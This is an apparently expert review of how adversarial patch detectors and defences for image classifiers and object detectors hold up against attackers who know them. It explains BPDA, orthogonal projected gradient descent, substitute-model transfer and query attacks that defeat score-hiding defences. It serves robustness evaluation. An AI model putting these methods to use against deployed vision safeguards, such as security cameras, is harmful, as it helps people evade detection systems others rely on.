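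Arvinte and colleagues ran both versions on 256 correctly classified images, with a randomly chosen target class and 40 placements per image. About a quarter to a third of attempts succeeded on average. The patches had smoother textures and colour gradients than those of the unaware attacker, which suggests that the approximate gradient carried information about the detector. The paper does not state the loss. It is probably the combined function, since the system already computes it, but readers cannot confirm this or check the loss for the faults that have weakened other full-knowledge tests.

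### How an attack with full knowledge can still fail

A common fault is a loss that can improve without bringing the attack closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues found this in tests of a defence that has one detector for each class and checks an image only with the detector for the predicted class. The defence's designers had attacked it by raising the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. This attack could raise the "cat" detector's score when the classifier predicted "dog", which would not affect the result. For each wrong class in turn, Tramèr and colleagues first fooled the classifier into predicting that class, then raised only that class's detector score. With the false positive rate at 5%, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

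Losses with many terms are also risky. Another detector's designers added four terms without weighting them, one for fooling the classifier and three for passing the detector's checks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term outweighed the others, so they dropped the combined loss. They made an image that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, blended it with the original, and used binary search to find a mixture that passed every check. The detector caught none of these images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

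A similar attack would be easy to try on the residual detector, by blending a strong patch with the pixels it covers until the residual is faint enough to pass. This might work, because even against attackers unaware of the detector, its accuracy was only 85.62% on restricted patches, compared with 98.55% on unrestricted ones. Arvinte and colleagues attribute the difference to the restricted patches blending in better.

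Some losses have a gradient everywhere but are still hard to minimise. One detector measures how far an image is from its nearest neighbours in a set of clean images. The gradient is based on the current neighbours, but different ones become nearest as the image moves. The detector's designers tried to minimise its score and the classifier's loss together, but never succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* ignored the detector and aimed for high confidence in the wrong class. This cut accuracy to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the attacked images as clean. An attack that includes the detector can therefore do worse than one that leaves it out, so a tester should run both.

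Too few steps can have just as large an effect. Tramèr and colleagues re-ran an attack on a group of networks trained to disagree with one another. The designers had used 10 iterations and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250, and more iterations made no difference. Running the attack three times from different random starting points brought it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%, although all of these attackers had the same knowledge.

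The paper on the residual detector doesn't show how the success of its full-knowledge attack changes between 2,000 and 10,000 iterations, or describe repeated runs at the same placement. The 40 placements are a partial substitute for restarts, but a failure at one placement could still be due to a bad starting point.

### When the two gradients conflict

Fooling the classifier and lowering the detector's score can require opposite changes to the same pixels. Attackers usually minimise the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that if λ is too large, the attack may reduce the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. They call this "perturbation waste", since the attacker has used up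 the permitted change lowering a score that was already low enough. The attacker does not know the right λ beforehand and may need to change it during the search.

Their simplest remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one condition at a time. While the classifier does not place the image in the target class, each step reduces the classifier's loss. When it does, each step reduces the detector's score. The attack can stall if every step for one condition undoes the last step for the other.

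Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the conflicting part of each step. Let a be the gradient of the classifier's loss and b the gradient of the detector's score. To reduce the loss without affecting the score, the attacker moves against

d = a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b

For example, if an image has two pixels, with a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1), then a · b = −2, so a small step against a would raise the detector's score. The formula gives d = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). Since d · b = 0, a small step against d leaves the detector's score almost unchanged, and since d · a = 8, it still reduces the classifier's loss. When the attack needs to lower the detector's score instead, a and b swap roles.

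The formula printed in the paper subtracts the wrong projection, if the notation has its usual meaning. In the example it would give (3.6, 1.2), which points the same way as a but is longer, and still disturbs the detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains detectors against adaptive attacks, repeats the formula. The code behind the results may well be correct, but anyone writing their own version should check that d · b is zero.

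For a patch attack, the attacker should also set both gradients to zero outside the patch before computing d. Otherwise d can be orthogonal to b over the whole image but not over the few pixels that will change. Taking only the sign of each component of d, as the usual PGD step does, can also stop d from being orthogonal to b.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors, using targeted attacks that made small changes to the whole image. The table shows the share of attacks that reached the target class without being detected, with the detector's false positive rate set to 5% and no pixel changing by more than 0.01.

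| Detector | What it examines | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Activations linked to weaknesses planted in the classifier | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations in the classifier's later layers | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second classifier that uses a wavelet transform | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
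| SPAM | Statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

When Bryniarski and colleagues let pixels change by up to 0.031, the selective method succeeded 99.6% of the time against Honeypot, and every other attack they ran succeeded 100% of the time. The orthogonal method did less than half as well as the selective method on Dense Layer Analysis, so it is not always the better one. They advise against applying their attack to new defences without thinking about how those defences work.

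The SPAM detector has the most in common with the residual detector, because it also looks for unnatural fine detail and has a step without a useful gradient. That step counts how often certain pixel differences occur together, and counts change in jumps. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of this step. They also replaced the detector's final decision stage with a small neural network, so the 98.8% applies to their reconstruction, not the original detector.

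Carlini and Wagner's combined function already avoids wasting some of the perturbation. When the input evades the detector but another class still outscores the target, that class also outscores the alarm, so the gradient comes only from the classifier. But a step along that gradient can set off the alarm again. If the residual attack did use the combined function, its steps against the classifier could have undone its progress against the detector, and an orthogonal version might find patches that it missed.

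### Whether the wavelet step received a strong enough test

Setting the residual's derivative to 1 is accurate for some parts of an image and wrong for others. Arvinte and colleagues use a Bayesian rule to decide how much to shrink each wavelet component, but the problem is easier to see with a simpler rule. Suppose the denoiser sets every component smaller than 0.1 to zero and reduces larger ones by 0.1. A component of 0.06 becomes 0, leaving all 0.06 in the residual. If it grows to 0.07, the residual grows by the same amount, so a derivative of 1 is correct. A component of 0.30 becomes 0.20, leaving 0.10 in the residual. If it grows to 0.31, the residual is still 0.10, so the true derivative is 0.

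The wrong derivative may help with large components. The true gradient doesn't push the attacker to shrink a component of 0.30, because shrinking it slightly doesn't change the residual. The approximate gradient can keep pushing the component down until it drops below 0.1 and the residual begins to shrink. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* mentions this use of BPDA on steps that have a gradient, but not a useful one.

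The approximation is more harmful for the broadest patterns, such as the overall brightness of a region. Denoisers usually leave these patterns unchanged, so the patterns add almost nothing to the residual. With a derivative of 1, the attack treats them as detectable and may give up the changes in colour or brightness that a smooth patch depends on, even when those changes would have fooled the classifier without risking detection.

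Tests of other defences don't settle how much this matters. Tramèr and colleagues examined one that compresses images by keeping only their strongest frequency components, a method similar to wavelet denoising. They found that every step was already differentiable and only needed rewriting in software that computes gradients automatically. An ordinary attack then changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended classifier. The wavelet denoiser could probably be rewritten in the same way, although Arvinte and colleagues call it non-differentiable.

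A more precise gradient does not always strengthen an attack. The ME-Net defence deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues first treated the whole process as the identity when computing gradients, which left 35% accuracy. Averaging gradients over 40 random deletions reduced this to 15%. They then found that the reconstruction was far from the identity, but the attack became slightly weaker when they used the true gradient for the deletions and the approximation only for the reconstruction.

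The full-knowledge attack on the residual detector got far more patches past it than the unaware attack did, so the approximation works to some extent. Because the forward pass is exact, the measured success rate is a lower limit on what such an attacker can achieve. But Arvinte and colleagues tried only one approximation, so their result doesn't show how much higher the true rate is.

A tester could check the approximation by changing a patch slightly, predicting the change in Y from the approximate gradient, and comparing the prediction with the real change. The tester could also avoid the denoiser's gradient entirely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a method called reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the preprocessing step leaves unchanged. Against the residual detector, the attacker would build the patch from broad,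 smooth patterns that survive denoising. The inside of such a patch would leave almost no residual, whatever the detector's weights. Its border might still show up as an edge, so the attacker would also have to match the colours around it.

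## Limited-knowledge tests: substitute detectors, transfer and queries

An attacker without a detector's weights cannot compute its gradients, but can train a substitute detector and use the substitute's gradients instead. This often works because an image that fools one model tends to fool others trained for the same task. An attacker who can submit images to the real system can also learn from its outputs.

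### Building and attacking a substitute

In Carlini and Wagner's procedure, the attacker collects training data similar in size and quality to the defender's and trains a substitute detector on it in the same way. The attacker then runs a full-knowledge attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the real system. The transfer rate is the share of those images that succeed against the real system.

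Grosse and colleagues' classifier and detector are a single network, so the attacker in the split-half test has neither. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the same test on two undefended networks, to separate the effect of the detector from the effect of not having the weights. Attacks transferred 98% of the time in both cases, with a mean distortion of 5.1 without the detector and 5.3 with it.

The detector adds only 4% to the distortion needed by an attacker who lacks the network's weights. On the defended network, this attacker needs more than twice the 2.26 needed by an attacker who has the weights, but the undefended network shows almost the same increase, from 2.05 to 5.1.

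Attackers can often improve transfer by making larger changes to the image. Suppose the substitute raises an alarm at scores above 0.50 and the real detector at scores above 0.45. An image that scores 0.49 on both evades only the substitute, while one that scores 0.30 evades both. Carlini and Wagner saw this effect with the detector by Metzen and colleagues. Digits that only just fooled one copy of the detector also fooled the other 84% of the time. When the attack aimed for high confidence, the rate rose to 98% and the distortion grew by 28%. For the detector that switches off random parts of the network, the rate rose from 90% to 98% with 15% more distortion.

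The attacker may not need much data. When Carlini and Wagner tested the detector that checks how typical the classifier's activations are, they gave the defender 95% of the training digits and the attacker the other 5%. The attack still succeeded, with no extra distortion.

Transfer was harder on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner needed about four times as much distortion for attacks that transfer as for attacks that do not. An attacker with an unrestricted patch cannot add distortion in this way, because the pixels can already take any value and the area is fixed. Patches may therefore transfer less often than whole-image attacks, whatever the detector.

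### The 15.22% transfer rate

Arvinte and colleagues trained a substitute with four convolutional layers on the residual detector's data and decisions, using the same penalty on large weights, and it reached 98% validation accuracy. They then made high-confidence patches to attack the classifier and substitute together, 40 for each of 256 test images. The attacks' transfer rate was 100% against the classifier alone and 15.22% against the classifier with the real detector. The researchers concluded that their method resists the transfer of high-confidence attacks.

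The 100% does not really measure transfer, because the attacker has the real classifier and any patch that beats the classifier and substitute together has already fooled it. But it does help to interpret the 15.22%. In the paper's other tests, even attacks that ignored the detector did not always fool the classifier. Unrestricted PGD patches succeeded 82.21% of the time, and targeted Carlini-Wagner patches 46.3%. The 100% therefore almost certainly counts only patches that had beaten the substitute, and the 15.22% probably does too. If about a third of attempts beat the substitute, as happened when the full-knowledge attacker faced the real detector, only about 5% of all attempts fooled the real system.

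Even so, the substitute helped the attacker a great deal. When the attacker did not know about the detector, the detector missed about 1.5% of the unrestricted patches that fooled the classifier. When the attacker had a substitute, the detector missed about ten times as many.

Several features of the test may have kept the rate low. Arvinte and colleagues trained only one substitute, and they do not state whether it worked on residuals or on the images themselves. A network trained on whole images may learn to recognise patches by their colours, for example. The attacker would then work to hide colours that have little effect on the real detector. The substitute's 98% accuracy on ordinary images and patches does not rule this out, because two detectors can agree on nearly all of these and still disagree about patches designed to fool one of them.

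The patches may also have been less confident than they seemed. If the attack used Carlini and Wagner's combined function, the alarm's logit is (1 + Y) times the largest class logit. To keep it κ below a target logit of Z_t, the attacker needs

Y ≤ −κ / Z_t

With κ = 3, Y has to fall to −0.6 when Z_t = 5, but only to −0.1 when Z_t = 30. The attack can therefore reach a high κ by making the classifier very confident, while the patch stays close to the substitute's alarm threshold. A small difference between the substitute and the actual detector would then be enough to expose the patch. A tester can avoid this by setting a separate target for Y.

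How long an attack runs also affects how well it transfers. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see, and re-ran some of them. The attacks they examined in detail fooled the substitute models almost immediately, but running them longer often improved transfer. One attack's success against the real model rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Against a network trained to resist attacks, however, success peaked after about ten iterations. Neither the success rate nor the loss on the substitute showed when to stop. Testers have the real detector, so they can measure transfer throughout the run and report the best result.

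Arvinte and colleagues do not report how many of the 256 images had at least one patch that transferred, and this number cannot be calculated from the average. If a third of the 10,240 patches fooled the substitute, about 500 of those also fooled the real system. They could have come from as few as 13 images, with 40 patches each, or from all 256. In the full-knowledge tests, the share of images with at least one successful placement was about three times the average success rate.

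### What an attacker learns from queries

How much an attacker gains from querying the real system depends on what the system returns. Suya and colleagues distinguish systems by whether they return a score for every class, scores for the top few classes, or only the winning label.

Scores let the attacker estimate gradients without the weights. Let J(x) be the gap between the score of the true class and the highest other score. The attacker picks a random direction u for the patch's pixels, takes a small step μ, and computes

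g = [ ( J(x + μu) − J(x) ) / μ ] · u

Suppose an attacker moves the patch's colour values a step of μ = 0.01 in a random direction u, and the objective J, which the attacker wants to lower, falls from 2.00 to 1.97. The slope along u is −3, so moving that way helps. Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging over many random directions gives an estimate of the gradient. This takes fewer queries for a patch than for a whole image, because an 8 × 8 patch has only 192 colour values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Other attacks try random changes and keep those that lower J, without estimating a gradient.

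If the system returns only a label, it returns the same one for both queries in this example, and the attacker learns nothing about the slope. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that a strong attack needs dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels only. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores almost always succeeded.

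More information does not help an attacker who uses it badly. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading score-based attack to systems that reveal only the top score, and it mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label.

The residual detector needs to return only a class or an alarm. An attacker who has the classifier can compute all its scores privately, so the only new information is whether the detector raises an alarm. The simplest way to use this is to submit patches that evade the substitute detector and keep those the real detector does not flag. At a transfer rate of 15.22%, about one in seven would pass. The attacker can also add the real detector's answers to the substitute's training data, which corrects the substitute on patches where the two disagree.

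Starting with attacks made on substitute models can eliminate most of the queries an attacker needs. In one comparison, Square Attack, which uses class scores, needed an average of 2,317 queries per image. Suya and colleagues first made attacks on four substitute models and ran Square Attack only on images where none of these transferred. This reduced the average to 117 queries, and every attack still succeeded. The reduction might be different for an attacker who sees only alarms, not class scores.

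The number of queries allowed is part of the threat model. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) counts an attack as successful if it finds an adversarial image within a fixed budget of 2,500 queries. Other researchers allow anything from 1,000 to 100,000, so a success rate means little without the budget. In practice, fees, rate limits and the risk of attracting attention restrict the number of queries an attacker can make. An attacker who buys a device containing the detector can query it without limit, even if encrypted hardware hides the weights. Wearing a patch past a security camera, however, may give an attacker only one attempt, and they may never find out whether the alarm went off.

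### Defences that disguise the scores

Because scores are so useful to attackers, some defences alter them before release without changing the predicted label. Researchers have tested these defences on classifiers facing small changes to the whole image, not on patch detectors, but the results show what happens when a query attack adapts.

The defence AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) alters the published gap so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. Its linear version divides the gap J into intervals, for example 0 to 6 and 6 to 12, and reverses the order of values within each one. If the true gap falls from 5 to 4, the published gap rises from 1 to 2, so an attacker trying to reduce it rejects the change. A later version, AAA-sine, replaces the straight lines with waves, so that as the true gap falls, the published gap sometimes rises and sometimes falls.

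Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. both beat the wave version with an attack that reduces the published gap until progress stops, increases it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. Fu et al. also propose a defence that cuts each interval into narrow strips. The published gap rises with the true gap in half of the strips and falls as the true gap rises in the others, and the attacker cannot tell which kind of strip an image is in.

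The test used versions of Square Attack against the defences on 1,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table shows the percentage that a network called RegNet-Y still classified correctly after the attack. The annealing attack sometimes accepts a change that seems to weaken the attack, to escape dead ends.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Alternating attack | Annealing attack |
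|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| Random noise added to the image | 53.8% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| AAA, linear | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| AAA-sine | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

The linear version of AAA performed best under the ordinary attack but worst once the attack adapted. Fu and colleagues describe the 66.3% for their own defence as an equilibrium, the result when attacker and defender both use their best strategies. But even with no defence, the annealing attack left 61.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary attack. The lowest figure for Dashed Line Defense therefore comes from an attack that is weak even against an undefended model, and a better one may well exist. Fu and colleagues also did not try averaging the answers to repeated queries, the obvious way to counter random noise.

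*Random Logit Scaling* describes a different defence, which multiplies all logits by a random number for each query. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compares it with AAA-sine and with the paper's own defence, which changes the scores so that the attacker infers a misleading gradient. The tests allowed 1,000 queries per image and used two adaptive attacks, one that averages ten answers and one that alternates direction. The better of the two succeeded 40.53% of the time against AAA-sine, 36.19% against random scaling and 30.12% against the paper's own defence.

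The 30.12% success rate is too low as a worst case, because an ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded 33.83% of the time against their defence in what appears to be the same setting. Adapting the attack therefore made it less effective. Neither adaptive attack suits this defence, since averaging counters randomness, which the defence doesn't use, and the alternating attack was designed to counter AAA. With 33.83% as the worst case, their defence still has the lowest figure of the three, but its lead over random scaling shrinks from about six percentage points to about two.

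The average number of queries that Javeri and colleagues report can also be misleading, because it covers only successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, their defence reduced the success rate of one version of Square Attack from 99.38% to 30.71%, and the average number of queries fell from 112 to 11. The average fell because the defence stopped the slower attacks, leaving mostly those on images whose label an attacker can change almost at once.

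Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both acknowledge that none of these methods hinders an attacker who uses only the labels. An attacker who can afford thousands of queries can ignore the disguised scores and run a label-only attack. A patch detector can more simply withhold its scores, because an operator needs to see only the alarm.

### What a low transfer rate supports

Hiding the weights gives little protection if the transfer rate is high, but a low rate shows only that patches made from a particular substitute mostly failed. For the residual detector, the full-knowledge attack found a working patch for 87.8% of images, so such patches usually exist. The attacker with a substitute had trouble finding them, but might succeed more often with a better substitute or a few queries.

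Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often an ordinary score attack can beat a randomised version of their defence, even with unlimited queries. If no single step changes the true gap by more than 0.5, the intervals have length 6, and a strip is equally likely to rise or fall, the limit is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. The proof assumes that the attacker accepts a change only when the published gap falls, so it does not apply to an attacker who alternates direction or looks only at the labels.

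A low transfer rate is more convincing if the attacker had better substitutes. For the residual detector, one substitute should have the same architecture and work on residuals, differing only in its random starting weights and perhaps its training images. The tester should also attack several substitutes at once, which is a standard way to improve transfer, try different confidence levels, and count a success on an image if any of these attacks works. If the success rate per attempt stays near 5%, hiding the weights probably does make attacks harder for someone who cannot query the system, but if it approaches the full-knowledge attacker's 32.05%, hiding them adds almost no protection.

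## How patch defences fare when the attacker knows them

The residual detector lost much of its protection once the attacker had its weights. Researchers have tested other patch defences the same way, first with patches that target only the underlying model and then with patches that also target the defence. Most of these defences find the suspected patch, cover or weaken it, and pass the image to the model without raising an alarm. The tests therefore measure how often the model still gives the right answer.

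### Two early defences

Digital Watermarking, which Hayes proposed in 2018, looks for pixels that have an unusually strong effect on the classifier. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss for every pixel, finds regions where large gradients cluster, and blanks them out. Local Gradient Smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues (2019), looks at the image itself. Neighbouring pixels in a patch tend to differ sharply, so the defence measures these differences, g(x), and darkens pixels where they are large:

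x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ g(x))

With λ = 1, a pixel of 0.9 where g is 0.8 becomes 0.18, while a pixel in a smooth area keeps its value.

Chiang and colleagues tested both defences on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used the same classifiers as the defences' designers and an attack closely related to PGD. With patches of 42 × 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, accuracy under Local Gradient Smoothing was 78% when the attacker ignored the defence and 14% when the attacker took it into account. Under Digital Watermarking, it fell from 56% to 13%. With patches of 60 × 60 pixels, accuracy fell from 71% to 3% under Local Gradient Smoothing and from 45% to 5% under Digital Watermarking. These attackers could only put the patch in a corner, so an attacker free to choose any position would do at least as well.

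Both attacks were simple. Against Digital Watermarking, Chiang and colleagues used BPDA, replacing the blanking step with the identity function when computing gradients. Naseer and colleagues had claimed that Local Gradient Smoothing resists BPDA, so Chiang and colleagues computed gradients through the smoothing formula instead. The defence also divides the image into windows and ignores small differences. These steps have no useful gradient, but the formula's gradients were enough for the attack to work.

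The example above shows why this might work better than the identity. With the identity, the attack treats a 0.1 change in the pixel as a 0.1 change in the classifier's input. With g at 0.8, the real change is only 0.02, or less if the change makes the patch sharper. The formula's gradient includes both effects and can steer the attack towards patches that remain effective after smoothing. A defence that resists BPDA with one approximation can therefore still fail against a better gradient.

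### Training the detector on adaptive patches

*PatchZero* tries to prepare its detector for attackers who know it. The detector is a neural network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. The defence thresholds these probabilities at 0.5 to create a mask, widens the mask by a few pixels, and fills it with the dataset's average colour.

Training has two stages. The detector first learns from patches that target only the classifier. Once it recognises these reliably, it trains on patches that target both the classifier and the detector, which the attack generates afresh at every step using the detector's latest weights. The second stage comes later because an untrained detector's gradients are almost random, and an attack that followed them would produce poor training examples.

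The table shows results for ordinary photographs from ImageNet, for aerial photographs from RESISC-45, and for object detection on the Pascal VOC dataset. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The last column shows the results if the defence masks exactly the right pixels. Object detection is measured by average precision (AP), which is 100% if a model finds every object without false detections.

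| Task | Patch | Attack | No defence | Attack ignores PatchZero | Attack includes PatchZero | Perfect mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2% of image | PGD | 14.35% | 75.60% | 55.46% | 81.42% |
| ImageNet | 2% of image | AutoPGD | 9.40% | 76.80% | 70.02% | 81.34% |
| RESISC-45 | 9% of image | PGD | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| RESISC-45 | 9% of image | AutoPGD | 1.7% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
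| Pascal VOC (AP) | 120 × 120 pixels | PGD | 6.5% | 41.5% | 35.1% | 43.0% |

PatchZero is much more robust than the two earlier defences, but the adaptive PGD attack still lowers its ImageNet accuracy by 20 percentage points. With a perfect mask, accuracy would be 81.42%, almost the same as on clean images, so nearly all the loss comes from errors in the mask rather than from what the patches hide. On the aerial photographs, the detector still found 98.8% of patch pixels under an adaptive attack, down from 99.8%, but the PatchZero paper notes that the missed pixels, often at the patch's border, can affect accuracy.

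The attack settings suggest that stronger attacks would do more damage. On ImageNet, PGD could give a pixel any value but took only 100 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could go from black to white only if every step went in the same direction. That is unlikely when the attack has to balance two models. AutoPGD took larger steps but could not change a pixel by more than 0.3. *PatchZero* also reports adaptive attacks on video, where both methods could use the full range of pixel values. For patches covering 5% of the frame, accuracy was 81.68% under PGD and 73.27% under AutoPGD. An unrestricted AutoPGD attack on ImageNet might therefore push accuracy below 55.46%.

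There is also a difficulty in the gradient. Let M be 1 for pixels the detector considers clean and 0 for pixels it assigns to a patch, and let x̄ be the average colour. The classifier receives

x′ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x̄

As long as the mask covers the whole patch, the classifier does not see the patch's pixels, so changing them affects its output only if the mask also changes. The attack then depends entirely on an estimate of how the mask will respond, which it makes by replacing the threshold with a smooth sigmoid. An attack that first lowered the detector's score directly and then targeted the classifier might find patches that this one missed.

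Accuracy also depends on whether the test attack resembles those used in training. *PatchZero* tested this with attacks that ignore the detector. A version trained on AutoPGD patches had 66.97% accuracy against Carlini-Wagner patches, compared with 77.41% for a version trained on Carlini-Wagner patches. The paper has no adaptive Carlini-Wagner result for either set of images. The image tests placed patches at random instead of searching for the worst position, so the figures are averages over typical placements.

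### Detectors that use many thresholds

Many defences look for regions where some quantity, such as the strength of a network's response, exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay just below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) proposes a detector that uses twenty thresholds at once. For each threshold, the detector marks the positions where the output of an early layer of the attacked model exceeds it. It then counts these positions, groups neighbouring ones into clusters, and records the number of clusters and how spread out they are. A small network uses the twenty sets of measurements to classify the image as containing a patch or not.

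The adaptive attacker can use the detector's score. The attack looks for a patch p that minimises

(1 − γ) · L(p) + γ · S(p)

where L is low when the patch fools the attacked model, S is the average detection score, and γ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and trained five patches for each. The task was to hide people from the object detection model YOLOv2 in the 288 test images of the INRIA dataset. Each patch covered 20% of the area of the person's bounding box and always lay at its centre, so the attacker did not search for a better position.

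When patches of this kind were made without regard to the detector, they fooled YOLOv2 in 80.90% of images, and SpaNN distinguished clean from attacked images with 97.57% accuracy. As γ increased, the patches evaded SpaNN more often but fooled YOLOv2 less often. Byrd Victorica and colleagues conclude that SpaNN is robust because the attack's effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's accuracy.

This conclusion depends on how good the attack was, and there are reasons to doubt it. Neither marking positions above a threshold nor grouping them into clusters has a useful gradient, and the paper does not explain how the attack gets around this. With γ = 0.95, fooling YOLOv2 counts for only 5% of the objective. The patches might become harmless and inconspicuous just because fooling the model has so little weight. To check this, a tester could keep the reduced weight on L, remove the detector's score,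 and see whether the results look the same.

The two rates also don't determine how many attacks succeed undetected. Suppose 40% of patched images fool the model and the detector flags 60% of all patched images. The share of patched images that fool the model without being flagged could be anywhere from 0%, if the detector flags every image that fools the model, to 40%, if it flags only images that don't.

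*Saliuitl*, by the same three researchers, uses the same measurements to detect a patch and then tries to undo its effect. It paints over the part of the image that corresponds to the network's strongest responses and runs the model again. It then lowers the threshold for what counts as a strong response and paints over a larger area. For object detection, it stops when it has tried every threshold or would have to cover half the image.

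Its adaptive test is similar to SpaNN's. The attacker reportedly knows the defence completely, and the attack again becomes less effective as it gives more weight to evading detection. The printed objective has the wrong sign, since maximising it would raise the detection score. However, the reported fall in detection accuracy suggests that the experiment used the correct sign.

The objective includes the detection score but not the repair, which may be easier to defeat. Saliuitl recovered the correct output in 59.09% of the INRIA images where a more natural-looking patch, made without accounting for the defence, had fooled YOLOv2. SpaNN's detection accuracy in the corresponding test was 90.15%. If Saliuitl's detector does about as well, many of its failures come from patches that it detects but cannot repair. An attacker could aim for such patches instead of hiding from the detector. For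 example, the patch could make the network respond strongly to other parts of the image, so that Saliuitl paints over the wrong area.

### A comparison of nine defences

The designers of PatchZero, SpaNN and Saliuitl each tested their own defence. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide an outside comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which tested nine defences without formal guarantees and two with them on images of pedestrians. Their dataset contains 94 patches, made with 13 attack methods against 11 object detection models. For attacks meant to hide people, they put a patch on every person in the image and did not search for the best position.

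*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* measures average precision (AP) for people, counting a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps sufficiently with the true one. Averaged over the 11 models, AP was 92.70% on clean images and 30.74% on patched images without a defence. The table gives each defence's average AP against ready-made patches, which target only the object detection model. The last two columns describe the adaptive attacks, based on the paper and its supplement. They give the outcomes in words because the paper has no table of AP values under these attacks.

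| Defence | How it finds a patch | AP, ready-made patches | Adaptive attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 60.88% | Designers' own | Easy to bypass |
| Adyolo | Extra "patch" class in an object detection model | 63.12% | Defence's output added to the loss | Weaker than PAD |
| NAPGuard | Object detection model trained on patches | 75.94% | Defence's output added to the loss | Weaker than PAD |
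| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings | 76.12% | Patch made to fit its surroundings | Largely unaffected |
| NutNet | Regions that an image-reconstruction network reproduces badly | 76.53% | Designers' own | Weaker than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Image-generating model with random steps | 56.23% | Designers' own | Less affected than NutNet |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Sharp differences between neighbouring pixels | 71.58% | Smoothness added to the loss | Easier to bypass than Zmask and Jedi |
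| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.71% | Designers' own | Relatively robust |
| Jedi | Regions with high entropy, meaning irregular pixel values | 58.85% | Designers' own | Relatively robust |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. In 2025, researchers reported a similar result for language models, whose defences did far worse against adaptive attackers than in earlier tests.

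SAC was already weak against unfamiliar patches that were not designed to evade it. On AdvCloak patches, its AP was 4.17%, compared with 59.04% for PAD. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger dataset, which did not include AdvCloak, its AP on these patches rose to 71.29%. This suggests that the original SAC mainly recognised patches like those in its training data, which makes it easier for an adaptive attacker to find a patch it misses. Zheng and colleagues tested the retrained version only on ready-made patches, so it may still be easy to bypass.

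Bypassing SAC did not take an especially sophisticated attack either. Zheng and colleagues did it easily by repeating the attack SAC's designers had used. *PatchZero* reports that this attack approximates the gradient of the mask with the identity function, and describes that as weaker than its own sigmoid approximation.

Local Gradient Smoothing also failed in Zheng and colleagues' test, although both the defence and the attack differed from those in Chiang and colleagues' test. Zheng and colleagues changed the defence to cover suspicious regions instead of smoothing them, because many recent patches are already fairly smooth. They then added a further reward for smoothness to the attack's loss. Patches can work without the sharp differences between pixels that they commonly have.

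### Robust defences and weak attacks

Zheng and colleagues give three reasons why some defences held up. PAD uses a complex model whose gradients are hard to optimise, DIFFender makes random choices, and Zmask and Jedi detect properties that patches need in order to work. The first two reasons explain why an attack may have trouble finding a successful patch, but not why such a patch would be rare. The third would be a better reason to trust a defence because it concerns the patches themselves.

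PAD searches the image for regions that seem unrelated to their surroundings or differ from them in texture. It then draws the mask with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects. According to the supplement, gradients cannot be traced through Segment Anything, so the attack on PAD used no gradients from the defence and only adjusted the patch to match its surroundings. The attacks on Adyolo and NAPGuard, by contrast, included each defence's output. PAD therefore faced a less direct attack than the defences it outperformed.

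An attacker may be able to get around the missing gradient. Segment Anything is a neural network with public weights, so an attacker can compute gradients inside it. The steps that turn its output into a mask may block those gradients, but BPDA was designed for such steps. An attacker could instead target the earlier stage, which decides which regions look suspicious, because Segment Anything has little to outline if that stage finds nothing.

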